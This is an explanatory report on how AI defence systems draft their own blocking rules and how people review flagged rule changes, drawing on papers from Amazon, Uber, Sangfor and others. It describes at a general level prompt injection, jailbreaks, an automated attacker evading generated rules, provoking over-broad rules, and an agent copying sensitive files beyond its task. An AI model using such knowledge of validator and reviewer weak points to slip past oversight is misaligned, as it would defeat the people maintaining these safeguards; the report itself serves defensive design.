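# Human review of rule changes flagged by AI defence systems

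## What a rule-change flag is and who receives it

An AI defence system is software that monitors an AI application or a computer network and blocks, alters or reports whatever its rules forbid. Some of these systems now draft their own new rules after an attack gets through, and automated tests check each draft. If the tests are inconclusive or every draft fails, the system refers the problem to a person by sending a notice called a flag.

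The defence around a customer-service assistant can work at two points. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement at Uber, where one check screens the customer's message before it reaches the assistant and another screens the assistant's reply before it reaches the customer. Either check can stop the exchange.

A rule is a stored instruction that the defence applies to all later traffic. The simplest kind is a text pattern. The system in Slater's *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) drafted one after a request about teaching children to use firearms. The pattern looks for "teach", "instruct" or "show", then "children" or "kids" within twenty characters, then "firearm", "gun" or "weapon" within another twenty. It would also match a teacher who writes "show children why a gun is dangerous". Another kind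 of rule is a similarity threshold. Software turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the rule blocks any message whose numbers are close enough to those of a recorded attack. A rule can also be a policy in plain language, which a language model then applies. Some defences have no readable rules. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), distinguishes pattern-matching from classifiers, which adapt through retraining. A reviewer cannot read a retrained classifier line by line and has to judge it by its test results.

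### Why defences draft their own rules

Companies automate rule changes to respond to new attacks faster. A fixed defence stays open to a new attack until somebody has diagnosed it, written a fix and released it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work took 40 to 90 hours per threat at the Chinese security company Sangfor, where the team could handle three or four threats a month. The paper's automated pipeline takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The backlog at Amazon Web Services was worse. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US National Vulnerability Database published over 15 times more high-severity software flaws than an internal team could write detection rules for by hand.

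Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet, so Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, have a language model rewrite the defence using records of its failures. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise describes a system that adds a rule to memory when it detects a violation.

Slater's system drafts a rule in about two seconds, but Slater points out that an attacker who understood the system could feed it prompts chosen to provoke over-broad rules that block legitimate users. Nobody tested this attack in the study, but it is one reason to keep a person in the process.

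### One leak, from attack to flag

In an invented example, a company's support assistant answers questions about customers' accounts. Someone posing as a customer's bookkeeper asks for an export of the account and receives the customer's name, address and two years of payments. An hour later, a monitoring program that reviews finished conversations detects the leak.

The defence system uses the transcript to draft a rule that blocks every message asking for an account export. The draft is a proposal, a rule change that is not yet in force. It is a tightening because it would make the defence block more; a change that made it block less would be a loosening. The proposal must pass a set of automated tests called the validator. This company's validator contains 20 recorded attacks and a sample of 1,000 legitimate requests. The rule stops 19 of the 20 attacks, missing one that asks for "everything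 you have on file" without mentioning an export. It also blocks 30 of the legitimate requests, or 3%.

Three per cent is in the same range as real systems. The rules that Slater's system wrote blocked 4.38% of harmless prompts on average over five runs. Because the rule here blocks every request for an export, the 30 people affected are all the customers in the sample who wanted a copy of their own data. For them, the service has stopped working. The figure is low only because such requests are rare, and the rule does not separate thieves from account holders at all.

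This is a general difficulty, because the thief and the account holder ask for the same thing. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test set around it with fifty operations, each in four settings, two with valid authorisation and two without. A guardrail that always blocks gets half the cases wrong. On a second set of requests, adding another automated reviewer behind an accurate one removed one wrongful approval but turned away 171 lawful requests. The researchers also warn that repeated false refusals may lead people to switch the guardrail off, though they did not test this.

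A validator needs legitimate requests as well as attacks, and even with both it can still miss damage. With one of the language models that Ruan and colleagues tested as a rule-writer, the success rate of attacks through an agent's stored memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks. But the share of users' own tasks that it completed during an attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%.

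The system can deploy the rule, retry with a new draft, reject the proposal, or ask a person. Suppose the company lets a rule go live without review if it stops at least 18 of the 20 attacks and blocks no more than 1% of legitimate requests. A rule fails if it stops fewer than 10 attacks or blocks more than 5% of legitimate requests. The export rule falls between these limits, so the system retries. A narrower draft, which blocks only export requests that mention a third party, affects very few customers but fails because it stops only 8 attacks. Further drafts do no better, so the system goes back to the export rule and flags it for human review.

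Not every real system has all four outcomes. Slater's system applies a new rule immediately and lets operators switch it off afterwards. At Uber, no new policy takes effect without human review, however well it performs in testing.

### A gap still open, or a decision to make

The company's export rule is an uncertain proposal because it neither clearly passes nor clearly fails its tests. The reviewer who receives the flag has to decide whether to put the rule into force, refuse it or narrow it, and can use the test results to help. The decision involves a factual question about whether the rule would stop next week's attacks, and a value judgment about how many customers the company is willing to turn away to stop one thief.

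Suppose instead that every draft had failed. The company would then have a rejected proposal, and the flag would mean that a known gap is still open. The person who posed as a bookkeeper can write in again tomorrow. A reviewer could easily miss this, because "validation failed" sounds like a danger averted and a bad rule has stayed out of force. With no rule to approve, the reviewer has to find another remedy, such as writing a rule by hand or disabling exports until one exists, or knowingly accept the risk.

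This happened at Sangfor, whose system faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026 and closed 14. The exception was an attack in a language with little text for models to learn from. After two automatic attempts failed, the problem went to the company's blue team, its in-house defenders. Ming and colleagues say the attempts failed because the models that generate the training examples are weak in such languages. A third attempt would therefore probably have failed too.

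A reviewer who cannot tell whether the system rejected a proposed rule change or was uncertain about it may close the flag that most needed attention. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approval steps in AI workflows, has the software record why it asked for review, including the failed checks, the applicable rules and the resulting decision. A rule-change flag that included this information would be hard to misread.

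A flag passes a decision from the automated system to a person with authority to make it, which is called escalation. That person's role and employer vary. At Amazon, security engineers get each proposed rule through the company's internal code-review tool. At Uber, developers or security analysts look at ambiguous cases. Sangfor's blue team works for the vendor of the defence, whereas in enterprise review the organisation that runs the system does the examination. In many organisations the natural first recipient is the security operations centre, the team that monitors the organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. That team may lack the knowledge needed to decide on the export rule, because the people who know why customers ask for exports work in customer support.

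### Terms for errors and attention

A false positive is a harmless item treated as harmful, such as one of the 30 blocked customers. Tightening the rules tends to produce more false positives. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their list of permitted ones, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of harmless messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

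Flags can also be needless. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to need a person's attention. If 10 of a month's 40 flags did, precision was 25%. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad cases sent to them that they stop. A reviewer who receives ten harmful rules and rejects seven has a catch rate of 70%.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows from many alerts, most of which need no action. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define it by three measurable quantities: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or by skimming for the highest severity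 scores. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the effect with two guards for a coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. Most people would call the second safer, but its reviewer is likely to be clicking "approve" out of habit by the time the dangerous action arrives. (The paper's results come from modelling; it did not observe human reviewers.)

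Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, is one cause of alert fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. For example, a reviewer might read "19 of 20 attacks stopped" and approve the export rule without asking who the blocked customers were. The machine's assessment can be too generous. In a small comparison at Amazon, Garg and colleagues found that for three of nine draft rules, the model grading them had missed limitations that human reviewers had noticed.

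### Approving a rule and approving an action

Most of the available evidence on human approval is about single actions rather than rule changes. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software, asks permission for one step, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment. A wrong answer does damage once, though the damage may be severe, whereas a wrong rule repeats its mistake on every matching message until somebody notices. If the invented company's assistant handles 5,000 legitimate requests a day, the export rule turns away about 150 customers daily, and some of them will never complain.

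Reviewing a rule also differs from reviewing an action. The reviewer of an action can see its circumstances, but a rule will apply to messages that nobody has written yet, so its reviewer depends heavily on the validator. Some permissions fall between single actions and rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that coding tools let users approve a step once or grant a broader permission for a session or longer.

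*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers the closest direct comparison of setting rules with approving single actions. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another left the review to a model. A third group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

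The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This seems to be because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan studied people's rules for their own affairs, with no machine-written proposal or test results to read, so the experiment is better evidence that people avoid committing to a rule than that they judge rules badly.

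How well findings about the review of single actions apply to rule changes depends partly on how many changes people must review. In a test covered by Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command swapped in partway through a session, according to figures relayed by the programmer Simon Willison. Sangfor's team, with 15 threats in about two months, has far less repetition to dull its attention. But Slater's system wrote about 240 rules in response to 520 attack prompts, and a company that sent each rule to a person would soon have the same problem seen with coding agents.

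### The kinds of evidence

The evidence consists of published system designs, theory, controlled experiments, records and accounts from working reviewers, trials of remedies, and incident reports. Very little of it directly tests human review of AI-proposed rules. The designs mainly report how well the finished defences perform and how much labour they save, and leave open how often the reviewers decided well. Even in the much larger literature on security alerts, only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed has evidence from production or the field.

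## How automated tests decide which rules reach a person

The invented company sent its export rule to a person because the test results fell between two limits it had set. Published systems work differently. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), engineers review the rules that pass every automated test, and rules that fail go back to the software that drafted them. Two academic systems retry a failed rule a few times and then drop it without notifying anyone.

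### RuleForge, from a published flaw to a code review

RuleForge, the AWS system, starts from a publicly known software flaw and writes a rule that recognises web requests exploiting it. Garg and colleagues give the example of a flaw in an add-on for Jira, a project-management tool. Attackers could read private files on the server by putting "../../", which means "go up two folders", into a web address. The rule requires both that sequence and the exact address of the vulnerable page, because the page address alone would match every ordinary user of the add-on.

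For each flaw, RuleForge drafts five candidate rules in parallel and can revise each up to five times. Each candidate is first tested on ten web requests written by a language model, seven malicious and three harmless. It passes if it classifies at least eight correctly. Amazon allows two errors because the model sometimes mislabels its own test cases. This allowance is generous for the harmless requests, though, because a rule that catches all seven attacks can wrongly flag two of the three harmless requests and still pass.

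The harmless requests are also the weakest part of the test, because the model has to make them up. A published description of a flaw often includes examples of the attack, but not harmless requests that resemble it, which are the ones an over-broad rule would catch.

Next, a language model is used a second time, as what Garg and colleagues call a judge, to score the rule from 0 to 1 on sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the estimated chance that the rule catches all the attacks described, and specificity is the estimated chance that it targets the flaw itself rather than something that merely accompanies it. A rule needs at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity. If it falls short, the judge's written reasons go into the prompt for the next revision. The stricter limit on specificity fits Amazon's priorities, since a false positive marks an ordinary user as an attacker.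 Garg and colleagues do not use the decision-theory method of setting each limit by how much harm the two kinds of error cause.

The system then runs the rule against a random sample of real web traffic, up to five billion records a month. If the rule matches requests from 10 to 500 internet addresses, the system looks those addresses up in records of known attackers, and the rule passes if more than 70% appear there. Rules that inspect the body of a request (the part that carries, for example, the contents of a submitted form) reach the engineer without this check.

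Each rule that passes the automated tests goes to code review, where a security engineer considers whether it is technically correct, whether it will catch the attack and whether it will flag innocent traffic. Any comments go back to the generator, and no rule enters production without the engineer's approval.

### Asking a language model to grade a rule

Amazon's team first asked the model that wrote each rule to rate its confidence in that rule. The scores were all between 0.7 and 0.9, too close together to separate good rules from bad ones, and a cut-off of 0.7 would have passed every rule.

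The team prompts the judge to estimate how likely a rule is to miss some of the malicious requests, and how likely it is to target a feature that only correlates with the flaw. The system subtracts each estimate from one to get the two scores. The scores were less accurate when the team phrased the questions positively, asking how likely the rule was to be right. Garg and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models are overconfident and inclined to agree with whatever they are shown. General questions about false positives and false negatives also gave worse results than Amazon's questions, which were based on what its own engineers look for in a rule.

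Two measures describe how good the resulting scores are. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen good rule scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring would achieve 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. Amazon's judge achieved 0.75, so the bad rule scored higher in about one pair in four.

The other measure, expected calibration error, shows how closely the scores match the actual share of good rules. If rules with a score of about 0.8 are good only 63% of the time, the error at that level is 17 percentage points. The judge's average error was also 17 points, so a company that wanted to have a person review every rule with less than an 80% chance of being good could not simply set the limit at 0.8.

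Both figures come from 100 rules, and the check on internet addresses determined whether each rule counted as good. The figures therefore measure how well the judge predicts the result of the next automated test. This is useful to Amazon because the traffic check is resource-intensive and the judge screens out rules that would fail it, but the figures give little evidence of whether the judge agrees with engineers. Another weakness is that Claude models both wrote and graded the rules, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that models may favour work from their own family.

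The only evidence on whether the judge agrees with engineers is the comparison of nine rules mentioned earlier, in which its reasoning matched the experts' on six. Coin tosses would produce six or more matches out of nine about a quarter of the time, so the result supports no conclusion in either direction, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale*, the company's account for general readers, repeats the figure without this warning.

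Amazon's team generated rules for 50 flaws twice, once with only the ten invented requests as a test and once with the judge added. The run with the judge produced just as many good rules, 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no traffic. The 67% fall is the best-known result, and the paper's abstract describes it as a production result, but it comes from this comparison.

In the second run, the judge screened out weak rules and also gave reasons that helped the generator revise them. In the first run, the generator learned only how many tests a rule had passed, so much of the gain may have come from better feedback. Amazon Science attributes the gain to using a separate judge instead of self-grading, but the first run had no self-grading to compare it with.

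### Replaying recorded traffic

Invented requests test a rule only against the cases a model generated. Many systems therefore run the new rule over recorded traffic to find out what it would have caught. Rules suit this kind of test well. In *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, researchers had a language model turn its assessment of a suspicious program into a written rule, then ran that rule against programs known to be harmless. Writing the assessment as a rule made it possible to test it on thousands of programs instead of applying it only to the original one.

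*RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) validates rules almost entirely with automated tests. The system takes a recording of malware's network traffic and writes rules for Suricata, a widely used program that scans networks for signs of attack. Each draft rule must load in Suricata without errors, raise an alert on the replayed malware traffic, and raise none on replayed harmless traffic. If a draft fails, a repair step revises it using the error or the traffic on which it failed.

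The researchers switched the checks on one at a time and tested them on 1,296 malware recordings. The table shows the share of harmless recordings that set off an alert, and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the alerts matched those from expert-written rules.

| Checks in use | Match with expert rules | False alarms on harmless recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Loads without errors | 0.456 | 0.091% |
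| Also fires on the malware recording | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Also silent on harmless recordings | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Replaying the malware accounted for most of the increase in rules that detected something, but it also raised false alarms by about 40%, probably because repairing a rule that had failed to fire sometimes made it fire too easily. Replaying harmless traffic removed nearly all the false alarms and left detection almost unchanged.

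A rule can still pass both replays for the wrong reason. A malware recording contains a lot of background traffic, such as update checks, so an alert on the recording doesn't prove that the rule matched the malicious part. Encryption makes this worse because it leaves less for a rule to match. The surviving rules fired on 91.1% of recordings with mostly unencrypted traffic, with a precision of 0.603, meaning that about 60% of their alerts fell on connections that the expert rules also flagged. They fired on more of the recordings with mostly encrypted traffic, 96.9%, but their precision fell to 0.349.

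Ur Rehman and colleagues recorded harmless programs running in an isolated test environment, which cannot reproduce the habits of a particular organisation. For example, signing in without a second proof of identity is a warning sign in some customers' accounts and routine in others, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules* (2026). AWS lets customers test such rules on their own traffic in a dry-run mode before the rules go live. To limit analysts' workload, *GenTI* (2026), another rule-writing system, replays harmless traffic and rejects any rule that would raise too many alerts.

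### A verifier with five harmless samples

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for AI agents that is the closest published parallel to the support-assistant example. The defence guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. When an attack gets past the existing rules, a language model drafts new ones and a program called the verifier tests them. The verifier accepts a draft if it catches every recorded sample of the attack and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. Otherwise, the draft goes back to the language model with the reasons it failed.

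With only five samples, a rule that blocked a fifth of all harmless content would still pass about 74% of the time, if the samples were selected at random from such content. Testing the rule on the invented company's 1,000 legitimate requests would reveal the problem, because the rule would block around 200 of them.

Liang and colleagues' figures suggest that the test let through too many over-broad rules. The verifier accepted 24 rules in their main experiment, and a later filter for over-broad rules removed 20 of them. The remaining four still cut the success rate of a new set of attacks on three agents from between 77% and 79.5% to between 38.5% and 39.5%.

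The design is also meant to prevent the opposite fault, a rule so narrow that it catches only the attack that prompted it. The generator works from a profile of that attack, which lists features such as length, keywords and how random the characters look, and from a few similar attacks in the archive. It never receives the text of the attack itself. The four surviving rules were still narrow. Liang and colleagues gave an automated attacker the rules' source code and five attempts at each of 113 blocked attacks, and it got 38 of them through.

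The system then wrote one more rule, which caught all 38. False positives on harmless content rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. Liang and colleagues call this a slight rise, and it may be for one update, but a defence that keeps rewriting itself will make many. A validator that tests each proposal separately could miss the cumulative rise. Suppose the invented company's system proposes ten rules, each of which blocks a different 0.9% of legitimate requests. Each rule is under the 1% limit and goes live without review, but together they block 9% of legitimate requests.

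A proposed rule can also run on live traffic without blocking anything. Liang and colleagues call this shadow mode, and their system uses it when it suspects an attack but has no sample of it. The rule only records matches at first, and can start blocking after seven days or 50 scans with no false positives and at least one confirmed hit. This is similar to AWS's dry run, but 50 scans would reveal little about a rule that wrongly flags one harmless item in a hundred, because such a rule would make no mistakes in 50 harmless scans about 60% of the time.

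### When every retry fails

RuleAutoPilot tries to repair a failed rule up to three times, then leaves it out of the final set. It attempted 247 repairs, of which 124 succeeded. By the end, 211 of the 1,296 malware recordings had no valid rule. Ur Rehman and colleagues aimed to produce rules without involving a security analyst, so nobody receives a list of those 211 recordings.

In a smaller comparison on 200 recordings, RuleAutoPilot produced no rule for 42. In 34 of those cases, the language model had classed all the traffic as harmless background and drafted no rule to test. A company that raised a flag only when validation failed would miss these cases, so it would also need a flag for attacks that led to no proposed rule.

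Liang and colleagues' system stops after five rounds of drafting, or earlier if it uses up its budget for the language model. Of 77 runs, 59 ended without an accepted rule: 31 ran out of rounds, 21 ran out of budget and seven failed to generate a usable draft. The system stores the lessons from a failed run for later attempts, and the paper describes no step that passes the problem to a person. For four of the nine families of attack in the experiment, between 83% and 100% of attacks still succeeded after the update. An operator who looked only at the list of new rules would have seen four that worked, but not the gaps that remained.

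A person could feasibly review every failed run in this case. By default the system makes at most ten runs a day, so at the same failure rate a reviewer would receive at most about eight flags a day. How useful those flags would be depends partly on why the runs failed. In a separate trial, Liang and colleagues gave the generator all the missed attacks at once and got no rule, because a rule had to catch every sample and the samples had too little in common. When they supplied the attacks one family at a time, the system produced four rules, and the share of unseen attacks it detected rose from 16% to 30%. A reviewer who knew that a failed run had mixed unlike attacks could separate them and try again.

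At Amazon, a failed candidate goes back to the generator with an explanation. Garg and colleagues do not describe any way for a case to reach an engineer in the production system once all five candidates have used up their revisions. They also built a prototype in which a language-model agent chooses among tools that write different kinds of rule, a tool that refers the case to a security engineer, and a tool that abandons the task if the document describes no vulnerability. When the first rule-writing tool failed in a test, the agent tried the others and then referred the case to an engineer.

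All of those tools were simulated and returned realistic success and error messages. The test therefore shows that the agent could choose the right option in a few prepared situations. No engineer received an escalation, so the test doesn't show how often real cases would need escalation or whether the engineer would have enough information to act.

Another Amazon experiment suggests what the escalated cases might look like. The team gave RuleForge ten flaws described in ordinary prose, such as blog posts and official notices, and let it decline if the information was insufficient. It wrote eight rules, and human evaluators judged four of them unsuitable, most often because no rule based on web requests could have stopped the attack. More drafts would not have helped with those flaws, and probably would not have helped with the attack that defeated Sangfor's system. An engineer who receives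 such a case needs to know that this type of rule cannot work.

The defence that Ruan and colleagues designed has no acceptance test, so no proposals are rejected. Each revised version replaces the last, and the next round of attacks shows whether it was an improvement. The loop counts a loss of usefulness as a failure that needs correcting, yet after five rounds one of the models had still produced the defence mentioned earlier, under which most of users' own tasks failed during an attack.

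### Amazon's limit on volume

RuleForge could have produced more rules than it did. Garg and colleagues say that Amazon deliberately limited the number of flaws the system processed to avoid overwhelming the engineers who do the final review. Even so, they report a 336% productivity advantage over writing rules by hand during the last four months of 2025.

The limit takes effect before drafting starts, when RuleForge ranks the flaws that have no rule yet and works down the list. It gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and those in widely used business software. Engineers then review every rule that passes the tests, whereas the invented company lets clear passes go live and has people review only the doubtful ones. Because Amazon has a person check every new rule, lower-ranked flaws go without a rule for longer.

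The new process also changed the reviewer's role. According to Amazon Science, an analyst used to study the attack code, write the rule and tune it against traffic logs before a second engineer reviewed it. With RuleForge, the reviewer may be the first person to look at the rule, and catches errors that the author would once have caught while writing. Neither account measures how this affected the quality of review.

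### What designers measure

A designer's report is good evidence of how a system works and which tests a rule has to pass. It can also show that one version beats another on the designer's own test, as the comparison of 50 flaws does. But the designers choose the test, the baseline and the figures to publish. Garg and colleagues leave out absolute numbers to avoid revealing how much Amazon can detect, and they don't say how many rules its engineers reject. Even if they reported that engineers approved 98% of rules, the automated tests might be excellent or the engineers might have stopped reading closely. Somebody would have to re-examine a sample of approved rules to find out which.

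The usual measures of rule quality can also hide the effect on the people who handle the alerts. On the 200-recording comparison, Ur Rehman and colleagues compared their system, running on a free model, with the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, running on a stronger one. The two had nearly the same average precision, 0.523 and 0.536. But RuleAutoPilot's rules raised 1.17 times as many alerts as the expert rules did, and Claude Code's raised 10.99 times as many. An analyst would notice that difference on the first morning. (Precision here is an average over recordings, so a few very noisy ones barely affect it.)

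They also acknowledge that their main score measures agreement with an existing public set of expert rules, so a rule that detects the same malware by a different but equally valid sign scores lower. They say that only alert data from a live deployment could show whether the score reflects how well rules work in operation. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* tests a rule-writing tool from the email security company Sublime Security. It similarly compares machine-written rules with human-written ones, using measures modelled on how experts assess rules.

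Few designs involve people enough for researchers to measure their decisions. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 systems that use language models to write network detection rules and found no reported way for a person to give feedback in ten of them. The researchers also asked ten experts whether they would adopt rules written by one of the better models. The largest models produced rules with valid syntax up to 90% of the time, but the experts considered only 37.5% of the rules they reviewed correct and deployable, mainly because the rules were too general. The researchers had already removed rules with obvious fabrications, so the experts would probably have accepted a smaller share of the unfiltered rules.

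The percentage is rough because it comes from ten experts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a syntax check alone would send reviewers mostly rules they would reject. The study treats the experts' opinion as the standard, so it doesn't test how accurate their judgments are. That test would require rules whose faults the researchers already knew.

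## Who may approve a rule, and what applies while they decide

The experts who rejected most of the machine-written network rules had no power over a live system. In a working defence, a rule may affect customers before the person with that power has read it. Some published designs put a new rule into force within seconds and let people object afterwards, while others hold every change until somebody approves it.

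### Rules that take effect before anyone reads them

Slater's system activates each rule as soon as software confirms that its format is right, without first trying it on harmless traffic. If the language model returns a malformed rule, the system substitutes one that blocks only messages very close in meaning to the attack. Every detected attack therefore leads to a rule, and operators can only switch it off afterwards.

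This arrangement depends on somebody noticing a bad rule among about 240. Slater's results suggest checking text patterns first. The system's rules blocked 5% of 260 harmless prompts when it could deploy only text patterns and none when it could deploy only similarity rules, although a true rate of around 1% could also produce that second result. A company could let similarity rules go live at once and hold text patterns for review, but it would have weaker protection during the review. Similarity rules stopped only 36 of 520 attack prompts before they reached the model, compared with 279 for text patterns.

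*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that also adds rules without human approval. After each step, the agent checks whether it has caused an incident, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it repairs the damage where it can, abandons the task and writes a rule to prevent similar incidents. One such rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. In all 14 runs in which a coding agent had copied sensitive files, the new rule prevented a repeat.

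That rule would also stop an agent from copying a harmless template. Xiao and colleagues looked for false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in a simulated household and 35 in a web browser, and found none. But they counted safe tasks that the system mistook for incidents, which is a different error from a new rule blocking a harmless plan. The agent also failed to finish 27 of the browser tasks for reasons unrelated to the defence system, so the browser tasks tested the system less than their number suggests.

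The same researchers do want people to check the instructions that define an incident and the response to it. Some of the instructions a language model wrote were too narrow, covering a metal fork in a microwave but missing other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, amounting to a warning that microwaves can cause fires. The same model writes the blocking rules that take effect without review, so those rules could have similar faults. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing low-confidence decisions to a person but did not build this.

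With Sangfor's guardrail, people confirm the threat instead of approving the fix. The system generates training data and retrains the guardrail only after the blue team has confirmed that an attack is real and supplied at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the process harder to poison. The step would also make it harder for attackers to provoke over-broad rules, the attack that worried Slater.

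Test scores decide most of what follows. The measure is F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the guardrail misses threats or blocks harmless messages. A retrained version is fit for release if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. That allowance starts afresh each round, so small losses could add up, though the published scores show no such slide. Below 90, the system generates new training data, and in between it runs a round of corrective training. The versions for attacks written in classical Chinese and for role-play attacks first scored 92.65 and 93.46, and corrective training raised them to 96.65 and 98.44. The invented company would have sent such in-between results to a person, but Sangfor's system settled them itself. Only a second miss sends the threat to the blue team. (Ming and colleagues also mention a release review,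 but only in passing.)

### KYA's four gates

Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes a system in which changes wait for approval by default. KYA, short for Know Your Agents, is open-source software that scores how risky an organisation's AI agents are. It adds up weights for features such as access to personal data, and an agent that scores 85 or more out of 100 needs explicit approval. The proposals are changes to these weights, not new filters. If an attack pattern emerges across many customers, the vendor can recommend that all of them raise a weight. A customer receives such recommendations only after switching the feature on, and each one has to pass four gates:

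1. Signature. The software checks that the recommendation carries a digital signature from a key that the customer trusts. If it does not, processing stops, and there is no option to apply the change anyway.
2. Expiry. Each recommendation has an expiry date, which the software checks when it saves the recommendation. This stops an attacker from resending an old one. The date limits only the offer, so a weight that the customer has already changed stays changed.
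3. Tighten-only. A higher weight is stricter. The software refuses a recommendation that would loosen the policy, and notifies the operator.
4. Operator approval. The software marks whatever has passed the other gates as "pending", and the change has no effect until an operator approves it.

A customer can relax the approval gate with an allowlist of weights for which it accepts changes automatically. These changes must still pass the signature, expiry and direction checks. A safeguard also stops a repeated download from replacing an operator's decision with an automatic one.

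The notice about a refused loosening is useful because the vendor may have made a mistake, somebody may have stolen its signing key, or the current weight may really be too strict. In the last case, the software will not fix the operator's problem. The one remedy in KYA is for the administrators of the whole platform to lower the default weights for everyone.

In Quadri's worked example, one bank misjudges a match on the US sanctions list, and the vendor recommends a stricter setting to other banks. A risk officer at one of them approves it, and the score of the agent that checks names against the list rises from 34 to 38. Quadri also put six attempted updates through the software, some stricter and some looser, and it accepted or refused each as designed. This tests the software's gates but doesn't show whether operators would approve changes they should refuse.

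KYA can also propose a change after an incident inside one organisation, and a person must approve this too. Quadri's reason is that a single false alarm could otherwise weaken the policy automatically, without anyone noticing. If a system accepts only changes that tighten the policy, a false alarm is more likely to make it needlessly strict.

### Tightening, loosening and changes that do both

The case for a tighten-only gate is that a wrongly loosened rule can let an attacker take data that the company cannot get back, while a wrongly tightened rule turns people away until somebody lifts it. The gate also limits what a thief could do with the vendor's signing key. The thief could forge recommendations that restrict customers' agents further, but Quadri's design would not let the thief push any weight below the platform's default.

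Turning people away is still harmful. The export rule would refuse about 150 customers a day, and in the European Union people have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. In Slater's comparison, Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety filter from Meta, stopped 479 of 520 attacks but also blocked 224 of 520 harmless requests. When Slater placed the self-improving system behind the filter, the system caught the remaining 41 attacks but couldn't restore the 224 harmless requests, because the filter had already blocked them.

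Removing a bad rule counts as loosening, so a strict tighten-only policy can stop a company from correcting its own mistakes. Quadri describes the limit in two ways. The software checks a customer's new weight only against the platform's default, whereas the formal statement of the design never lets a customer's weights fall. Suppose the default is 12 and a customer has raised it to 30 by mistake. The software would let the customer lower it to 20, but under the formal statement the mistake is permanent. A company that lets its night shift add a block should decide in advance who can remove it.

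Many changes have no single direction. The version of Sangfor's guardrail retrained for role-play attacks blocked 1.71% of harmless role-play messages, down from 66.87% for the original, which is a large loosening. The version retrained to catch requests for help with gambling detected 98.88% of them, up from 42.58%, which is a large tightening, but it also blocked fewer harmless messages. Ming and colleagues used the same process for both versions. A gate based only on direction would give no clear result for either.

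The tighten-only approach also works badly with a guardrail built on a list of permitted requests, such as Uber's. Each new product feature needs a new entry on the list, and each new entry loosens the policy, so a strict tighten-only gate would block every new feature. A company with this kind of guardrail needs a way to approve loosening safely.

### More approvers for changes that reach further

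*AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes Google Cloud software for correcting business agents after launch. The software was built for processing invoices, not for security, but it handles authority over rules in more detail than most defence systems do. An expert on the business describes a mistake in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a correction rule. Before the expert sees the draft, the software runs it on the case in question and on a sample of existing cases. If the rule matches cases it shouldn't, the model adds conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts. If unintended matches remain after three attempts, the expert gets the rule with a warning about them.

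Ordinary code enforces these checks, so the language model cannot skip them. However, they favour narrow rules, because the software treats every additional match as unwanted, even though some may be further examples of the same mistake. With the export rule, this procedure might keep adding conditions until the rule covered only people who call themselves bookkeepers.

The expert may approve corrections to individual kinds of case. Permanent changes to the core policy or to the agent itself need several approvers. Omran and colleagues suggest that some ordinary rules should also need a senior manager's agreement, to prevent people from slipping in malicious ones. This is a danger in invoice processing, where a correction can make the agent carry on with an invoice it had rejected.

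The software records who approved each rule and backs up the whole rule set before every change, so the company can undo it. It can also switch a rule off without deleting it. The published evidence is a working implementation for one kind of business and a set of software tests. It includes no figures on how well the experts decide.

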